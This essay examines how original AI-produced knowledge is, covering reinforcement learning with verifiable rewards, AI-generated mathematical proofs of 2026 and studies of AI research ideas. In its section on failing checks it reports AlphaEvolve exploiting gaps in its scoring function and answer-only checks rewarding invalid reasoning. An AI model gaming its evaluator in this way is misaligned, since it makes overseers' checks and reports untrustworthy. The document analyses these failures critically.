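AlphaEvolve stores its discoveries in a database and leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead has the model generate varied answers, then adjusts its weights to make those that pass an automatic check more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more often.

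Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer has probability p of being correct, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of tries (p = 0.001) has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries (pass@k with k = 1,000).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better when given one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did at 128 tries.

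Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. In a hypothetical example with two problems, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one try rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 500 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

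Training has this side effect because it can reinforce only what the model produces. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem during training. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being correct, all eight will be wrong 99.2% of the time, and the successful approach will get no reward. As training went on, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

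Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained models were reasoning in ways the base model couldn't. On two competition problems, the base model assigned about as high a probability to the trained model's answers as to the most typical of its own. They conclude that the training they studied brings out reasoning already present in the base model. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

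This is good evidence about the problems they tested, but "already possible for the base model" can mean very little in practice. Suppose p is 10⁻¹². A thousand tries would then have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer. Raising that chance to 63% would take a trillion tries, or about 32 years at a thousand answers per second. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. They avoid the problem by keeping the number of tries practical, up to about a thousand.

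Making existing abilities more reliable can also let a model solve long problems that it would otherwise almost never finish. If a model can do every step of a 40-step solution but gets each one right only half the time, it completes the solution with a probability of about 10⁻¹². If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, the probability rises to 13%.

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is *ProRL*, which researchers at Nvidia published in May 2025. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems, including logic puzzles, and took several measures to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model beat the starting model at many values of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every time. It improved most on the tasks where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from a stronger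 model's solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. The result suggests that short training on familiar kinds of mathematics is a poor guide to what longer training on unfamiliar tasks can do.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled try and all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting. Sustained training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

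### Combining two skills into a third

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested more directly whether reward can produce a new method. They invented an arithmetic of eleven numbers with scrambled names, so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Some problems give a starting number and a series of operations and ask for the result, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

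The researchers used problems with two to five steps to teach one copy of the model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to use either method at random. They then trained each copy by reward on problems with six to nine steps.

| Method taught | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before reward | After reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

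The third copy learned to match the method to the problem and became better at working backwards. Neither of the other copies discovered the method it hadn't been taught. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed no new methods.

Combining existing skills may be a more realistic route to new ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying two in a row. The model could then handle longer chains than any it had trained on. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. The skill it learned from rewards also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

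Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that when the initial teaching included two-part problems, reward extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those problems, reward achieved nothing, although the model had every component skill. They note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result but don't explain why. This may be because Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which a model can sometimes complete by luck, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three, where the model never succeeded and so never got a reward.

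Other experiments fit this explanation fairly well. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, which their training had not included. On problems that needed a qualitatively new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and trained models on them by reward. This raised the accuracy of a model with eight billion weights from 46% to 74% on chains of three problems, which its training had not included.

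The structure of a combination, as well as its length, affects how hard it is to learn. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reward could handle more numbers than they had practised with and produce arrangements of operations they hadn't seen. They mastered calculations that split evenly into two halves earlier than long, lopsided ones, some of which they still couldn't do reliably.

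The evidence suggests that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has, if the training problems include a few combinations it sometimes gets right. No experiment of this kind has shown reward producing a method unrelated to anything the model could already do.

### One word at a time

A verifier can only choose among the proposals it receives, so a repetitive generator limits what even a perfect verifier can achieve. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues studied this in their 2025 paper *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*. They devised toy tasks based on Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity, and counted how many of a model's outputs were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data.

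In one task, a model trains on examples from a hidden family tree, each naming two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new ones. The sensible approach is to choose a parent and then two of its children. But because the parent comes last in each example, the model always sees the correct siblings before it has to predict the parent during training. It can learn to infer the parent from the siblings and never learn to choose a parent first.

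Training models to predict several tokens at once gave more original results than ordinary next-token training. Starting each example with a meaningless random string also gave more original results, and it worked at least as well as ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling adds randomness separately at every token, whereas a random string at the start lets the model choose one overall plan and then follow it.

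These tasks are artificial, and a model that reasons in writing can avoid this particular problem by naming the parent before it begins its answer. But they show that a generator can learn every training example and still be bad at producing new ones, and compensating by sampling it more often takes a lot of compute.

### When the check fails

The approach needs a check that is reliable, hard to game and practical to repeat many times. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, but it still has to test thousands. If each test were a clinical trial like the one on Raynaud's patients, the search would make little progress. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments and call the need for an automatic evaluator the system's main limitation.

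A check on the final answer may also accept bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read their models' solutions to some very hard competition problems that the models had occasionally answered correctly. The model trained by reward had answered six of these, but for two of them none of its attempts contained a valid argument. A program that checks only the answer would still reward the attempts that got it right, and so make their faulty reasoning more likely.

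A strong search also tends to exploit gaps in its scoring function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem in which researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number, but scored its attempts only on perfect squares. It found the best solution for all perfect squares. Some of its programs reached the right result without using the principle that explains it, and one did well on only some of the numbers that aren't perfect squares.

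Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the system may change. When AlphaEvolve worked on the Gemini calculation, it could change how the computer divided up the work but not the underlying mathematics, so speeding up the program couldn't make its results wrong. For another piece of code, random tests were not enough, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

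Formal proof comes closest to meeting all three requirements. A proof checker such as Lean usually checks a proof in seconds or minutes, and would accept an invalid proof only if it had a bug. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, or whether the answer matters.

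## How original are the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026?

A proof checker doesn't test whether a correct proof is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted his post.

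The search was still useful because it recovered forgotten solutions. But the people who wrote those papers had made the discoveries. The announcement skipped the fourth step of Swanson's procedure, which is to remove anything already published.

A model can also write its own proof of a result that was already known. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others, such as number 728, had been open, but they were minor and were solved with known methods.

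Copying a proof is much harder when the solution hasn't been published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas (auxiliary results) from their own current research. According to Liu, expert reviewers judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's proofs correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. So by early 2026 these systems could prove results that they probably couldn't have looked up, though only a few specialists had been waiting for them.

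### Points at unit distance

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, where each also gave an opinion of it. Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

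The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, every interior point has four neighbours at that distance. Erdős did better by choosing a different spacing. The squared distance between two grid points is a² + b², where a and b count the steps across and up. 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Since a and b can be swapped and the steps can go in either direction, there are sixteen ways to move a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, each point far enough from the edge has sixteen neighbours at unit distance.

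This works because 65 = 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But it also multiplies the number of points the grid needs, by 17, then by 29, then by 37, and so on. Because each doubling requires the grid to grow by a larger factor than the last, the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.000001. Erdős conjectured that the same holds for every arrangement of points.

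The new construction keeps the requirements for each doubling constant. To see how, we can write a grid point as a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this arithmetic 5 is no longer prime, because it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images, so they have the same length, and dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Any two points that differ by this number are one unit apart. Every prime that splits gives a choice between two mirror-image factors, and that choice produces Erdős's doubling.

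A number field is what we get by adding some irrational or imaginary numbers to the fractions and allowing all the usual arithmetic. One example is the set of numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions. This field has degree 2, because it takes two fractions to write down each number. Adding √5 gives a field of degree 4. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single well-chosen prime splits into f mirror-image pairs and so provides f choices, whereas Erdős needed f different primes, each larger than the last, to get the same number of choices.

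Every number in such a field has f versions, which we get by swapping its irrational parts for their counterparts, as 1 + √5 becomes 1 − √5. The construction collects numbers whose versions all lie within a fixed distance, and plots only the first version of each as a point in the plane. This gives n points, where n is at most Cᶠ, and the average point has at least Bᶠ neighbours at unit distance, where C and B are constants and B is greater than 1. If C were a million and B were 2, the average point would have at least about n^0.05 neighbours, since 2 is roughly the twentieth root of a million. Erdős had thought it impossible for the average number of neighbours to grow as a fixed power of n.

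Two losses could cancel this gain. In most of these fields, some of a prime's factors aren't actual numbers, so only some combinations of them produce a number of length 1. The field's equivalent of whole numbers also tends to become sparser as the degree rises. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of ever larger fields in which both losses stay below a fixed factor per degree. With enough splitting primes, the gain outweighs both losses.

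The improvement is minute. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, the number of unit distances grows like n^(1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸). It would take about 2^(1.6 × 10³⁷) points for the extra power to double the count, so Erdős's grid is far better for any set that a computer could store. The conjecture is still false, because it covered every n, however large. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since found a better proof, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

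### What the model added

The companion paper credits the main ideas to earlier work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. It also identifies what none of them had done.

| Ingredient | Who had it before |
|---|---|
| Treating grid points as numbers and using primes that split | Erdős's 1946 grid amounts to this, in the simplest field |
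| Getting a number of length 1 from split primes by a counting argument | Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar argument, but needed only one number |
| Infinite towers of fields with bounded losses | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Primes that keep splitting all the way up a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Using such towers to arrange points | Coding theorists and people who study sphere packing, in high dimensions |
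| Letting the degree grow without limit to arrange points in the plane | Nobody, for this problem |

The last step looks small in the table, but Sawin explains why people missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one field of higher degree and use more and more primes. This gives exactly Erdős's bound, whatever the field, so people had no reason to expect a sequence of fields to do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

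The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people later improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI tool. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning. For most of it, the model tried to construct a counterexample, although experts widely believed the conjecture. It went through ideas from many areas quickly, and once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically.

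None of the nine disputes that the result is new and correct, and several call it beautiful, clever or outstanding. Tsimerman would accept it for any journal, and Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective. The nine differ on how much originality it took. Shankar concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like these nine would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's proof. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to bring them together.

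Wood may be right, but Tsimerman's experience counts somewhat against her. He had the right expertise and looked in the right direction, but stopped. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Bloom was less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. In his view, to find it a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe that other number fields could help, and know enough about infinite towers. Each was unlikely, and few people would have met all four conditions. He thinks mathematicians understand discrete geometry a little better now because they have learned how much number theory can contribute to it, but the proof gives them no powerful new geometric tools.

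Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by its "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", which is roughly the length of the shortest string of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Experts can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so he suggests a measure like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time they need once they have the right hint. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this measure includes computing time.

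For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and his second would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, which was to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. These three probably wouldn't be enough to finish the proof, but Gowers thinks the full list of hints would be fairly short. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer list, because they used several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening thinking the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, so he was relieved to learn that it had found a disproof.

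Even if Gowers is right about the length of the list, "look for a counterexample" was a valuable hint because hardly anyone believed one existed. He says it had never occurred to him to look for one. An expert who was 95% sure of the conjecture would have gained about 4.3 bits of information from learning that it was false, but less than a tenth of a bit from a proof that it was true.

The disproof is therefore original knowledge, and the clearest case so far of an AI system producing original knowledge with no human help on the mathematics. In Boden's terms it is mostly combinational, like Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil, but the model combined the ideas itself and the result didn't need a clinical trial to confirm it.

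One success is limited evidence of how often AI produces original proofs because, as Wood points out, it doesn't show how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. In one such study, Liu reports, Aletheia solved four open problems out of 700.

Credit is also harder to assign than it would be for a person. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and he asks whether they had this in mind when they wrote their papers. Wood notes that the model's paper didn't properly cite related earlier work. Colleagues would assume that a human author who left it out had never seen it, but nobody can assume that about a model trained on the literature.

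### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points in the complex plane where this function equals zero, apart from a family that is easy to list, lie on a single line. If he was right, the standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number is always very accurate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The formula overestimates this count by 38,263, and the hypothesis implies that the error is at most about 1.1 million.

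In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that slightly more than 5/12 of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude's work raised this to slightly more than 2/3. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the original request. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and that the people in charge did little more than encourage it.

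In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) then derived the same bound from two older papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. The new derivation suggests that the necessary methods were already in print but, as with Swanson's two groups of medical articles, nobody had put them together. Ye did, however, have the advantage of knowing which bound to aim for.

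James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Maynard may still have been right about the earlier approaches, because the new proof seems to take a different one.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises his account of who did what. He worked with Claude for months, and the timeline in his note runs through October and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He credits Claude with a specific suggestion about how long to make a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric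 function into another. He also admits to only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me" near the end of the work.

The proof settles a far bigger problem than the unit distance disproof, but it is weaker evidence of machine originality because a specialist chose the direction, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found it alone. The only account of what Claude contributed also comes from an employee of the company that sells it.

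The evidence that the proof is correct is much better. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its shared library, declared their "full confidence" in it. The two organizations used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument (Mint, 2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a checker written independently of Lean's own found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations.

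The formal statement is less likely than usual to differ from the intended one, because the hypothesis is short and Alpöge had to prove the version already in Lean's library, not one he wrote himself.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication.

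Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the same result, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier and that they were still going through it. If his proof holds up, a person reached the same conclusion at about the same time as Alpöge and Claude, or sooner. Their proof could still be original if its argument differs from his.

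### Are the ideas in the Riemann proof new?

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. From what people have extracted so far, this proof looks more like a new connection.

Michael Rubinstein outlines the basic argument in fifteen steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument links the distribution of primes with elliptic curves (a much-studied family of equations) and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. Number theorists have long used such arguments, but finding one here is surprising. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*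 (2026) similarly says that the breakthrough of 15 November came from combining several mathematical methods, and that Claude proposed an important idea for joining existing ones.

Nobody yet knows how much more the proof contains. Rubinstein's guide is 265 pages long and still a draft. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of them outright, and it takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. Understanding AI says the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it will give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere.

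Most of those 17 million lines probably contain no new idea. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code, and that the rest builds tools for it, often from established theory that Lean's library lacked. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check. Some parts of the rewrite needed completely different arguments. Even the short version is far longer than the list of hints that Gowers has in mind, because a checker needs every step, including those an expert could do without.

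Alpöge says that he and Claude have a proof, but he thinks it may show a gap in current mathematics. In a post described in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, he argued that a proof of the hypothesis ought to be simple, and that if it contains many hard steps, the existing framework may be incomplete. He thinks mathematicians still lack the right definition of an object that would make sense of these arguments, and he hopes work like this will lead to one.

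### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when an outside force pushes on the fluid, together with about 230,000 lines of Lean. A large swarm of agents produced the proof. Understanding AI counts this as solving one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, but Liu disagrees because the prize problem concerns a fluid with no outside force. The Institute's official description allows a force under certain conditions, which may explain the disagreement.

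The main idea came from humans. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach of making the equations fail through the force alone. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had begun working on it with Alpöge about a year earlier, using Anthropic's models. In August they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster announced this the night before OpenAI released its proof, and a bitter dispute about credit followed. Both teams were building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which matters more for originality than who announced first. Completing the work was still a great achievement, and Córdoba said he was "a little bit in shock".

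Critics also questioned whether OpenAI's formal statement matched the informal claim. Such a mismatch is more likely for fluid equations than for the Riemann hypothesis, because their definitions are more complicated. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without any force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu writes that nobody had independently checked the proof and that the pair hadn't yet released its numerical part.

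OpenAI's largest release came in October. Liu counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, while Understanding AI counts 706 "significant results". The two totals probably count different things, since OpenAI withdrew only three manuscripts, which would leave 719. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced fewer than one family of results for every ten attempts. Some of the claims would be milestones if correct, including a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

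About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn the three because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Liu's group ran its own error-finding system on eleven of the manuscripts and reports mistakes in every one. Liu has an interest in making that system look good, and a mistake doesn't always invalidate a proof. Even so, the release can't yet count as 722 pieces of original knowledge, or as 372, because many of them have not been shown to be correct.

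A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not where its author got the idea. In August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, and researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. Their concern resembles Mestre's complaint about ART, and outsiders would need the same kind of training records to settle it.

### When nobody has read the proof

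In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check a huge number of cases, which started a long debate about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof. But people had devised and understood the strategy, and the computer only worked through the cases. Alpöge, by contrast, said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. At the end of November, no mathematician had read even the short version from beginning to end.

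Tao regards producing and checking a proof as only part of the work, because someone also has to make it readable and fit it into the mathematics that others build on. He likewise values the Riemann hypothesis for what people expect to learn from proving it. The journalist Frank Landymore goes further in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), writing that if people can't fully understand such proofs, the proofs' usefulness is in question.

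The opposing view is that a verified proof is knowledge whether or not anyone has read it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true. These theorems become unconditional once the hypothesis they assume is proved, and mathematicians can then use them without understanding that proof. There is also a precedent for trusting a checker. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that in 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his proofs by computer because too few humans knew the area well enough.

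The second view seems right about the theorem. People know many things from instruments they couldn't build or explain, and several independent proof checkers are more reliable than most instruments, and probably more reliable than a few referees reading a 900-page manuscript. It would be strange to say that mathematicians don't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true when they have better evidence for it than for many published theorems.

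But the truth of the hypothesis was only a small part of what mathematicians wanted. Understanding AI notes that its truth surprised nobody, since mathematicians had assumed it for decades. Someone who was already 99% sure gained about a seventieth of a bit from learning it. Nearly all the remaining value is in the method, which might solve other problems or show why the primes behave as they do. The theorem already counts as knowledge, but the method is so far of little use to anyone who can't follow it.

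This may change quickly. By the end of November, two long expositions of the Riemann proof had appeared, one of 1,155 pages and one of 1,687. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had fully reviewed either. A checker would catch an error in the Lean code but not in the English that describes it, so a reader could still come away with a false explanation of a true theorem.

Mathematicians can check a result before they understand its proof, as another of Alpöge and Claude's results shows. In August Alpöge posted a 108-page construction that gives the six-dimensional sphere a complex structure, which roughly means that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. Heinz Hopf had raised the question in 1947, and an influential 1996 paper claimed that no such structure could exist. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement in Lean. Mohammed Abouzaid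 told Quanta Magazine that this gave mathematicians confidence in the statement, but the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

Other systems may be able to build on a proof before people have understood it. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the Riemann method to a further family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the proof's code compiles. However, the proof assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to verify that the code states them correctly.

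## How original are AI research ideas when experts examine them?

Mathematicians could use a computer to check the proofs, but most research ideas start as a page or two describing an experiment that nobody has run. No program can confirm that such a proposal is new, let alone that it would work.

Researchers have judged AI-generated research ideas by having experts rate them without knowing who wrote them, by carrying them out, by searching for earlier sources, and by measuring how much a system's ideas resemble each other. Most of this work concerns ideas about AI itself, because those can be tested using only computers, whereas the leukaemia drugs needed a laboratory.

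### Blind ratings

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or computer code. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It retrieved related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, dropped near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the machine's prose.

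Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in three statistical tests. When one of the study's authors picked the AI ideas by hand, their novelty average was 5.81. In overall score, the agent's own picks averaged 4.85 and the human ideas 4.68, which were too close to tell apart.

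The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the study compared people's middling ideas with AI ideas selected from a pool of thousands.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues randomly split them into two groups and checked whether the second group agreed with the first about which ideas were in the top quarter and which were in the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, agreed 66% of the time. When a reviewer spends half an hour on a proposal and calls it novel, she mainly means that she hasn't seen the idea before. Her verdict is therefore somewhere between Boden's personal and historical novelty.

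### The ratings after people did the work

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 other researchers to carry out some of these ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea within that person's preferred topics, using 19 human and 24 AI ideas in total. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work before writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results on the same scale.

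| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 ideas, that final difference could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the human ideas were better.

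Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work, but reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that nobody had mentioned before. Some AI proposals included more work than anyone could finish in three months. Reviewers had praised one of these for planning a test with native speakers of several languages, but the person who carried out the project used an automatic test instead. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, though excluding them from the analysis didn't change the conclusion.

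The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't change what other people had already published. Stricter reviewing is an unlikely cause, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Perhaps some AI methods sounded unfamiliar in the proposal but turned out to be ordinary once someone wrote the code.

Carrying out ideas is the best test of whether they work, but it is expensive. Each project cost about $2,700 in wages and bonuses, not counting computing and reviews. A good idea can also fail because it was implemented poorly. And a successful experiment is no evidence that an idea is original, because a method copied from an old paper would succeed too.

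### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written documents were plagiarised and to find the sources. Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were new proposals from the agent that Si and colleagues had built, 4 were examples those researchers had published, and 10 were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated system from the company Sakana.

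The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that every part of the method matched one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a large part of it mixed two or three earlier works. Eighteen of the 50 documents, or 36%, received a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to researchers whose papers were the supposed sources, and these researchers confirmed 12 of the cases, or 24% of all the documents. The experts considered only two documents completely new.

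People who are told to find copying will tend to find it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. A bigger problem is that the experts checked only AI-written documents, so nobody knows how many human proposals would fail the same examination. Some surely would, since one reviewer in the 2024 study complained that a human proposal was almost the same as an existing method with one extra step. Finding no earlier work is also weak evidence of novelty, because some Erdős problems considered open already had published solutions.

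Software might make the search easier, so Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and tested whether several tools could detect the copying.

| Detector | Copies caught |
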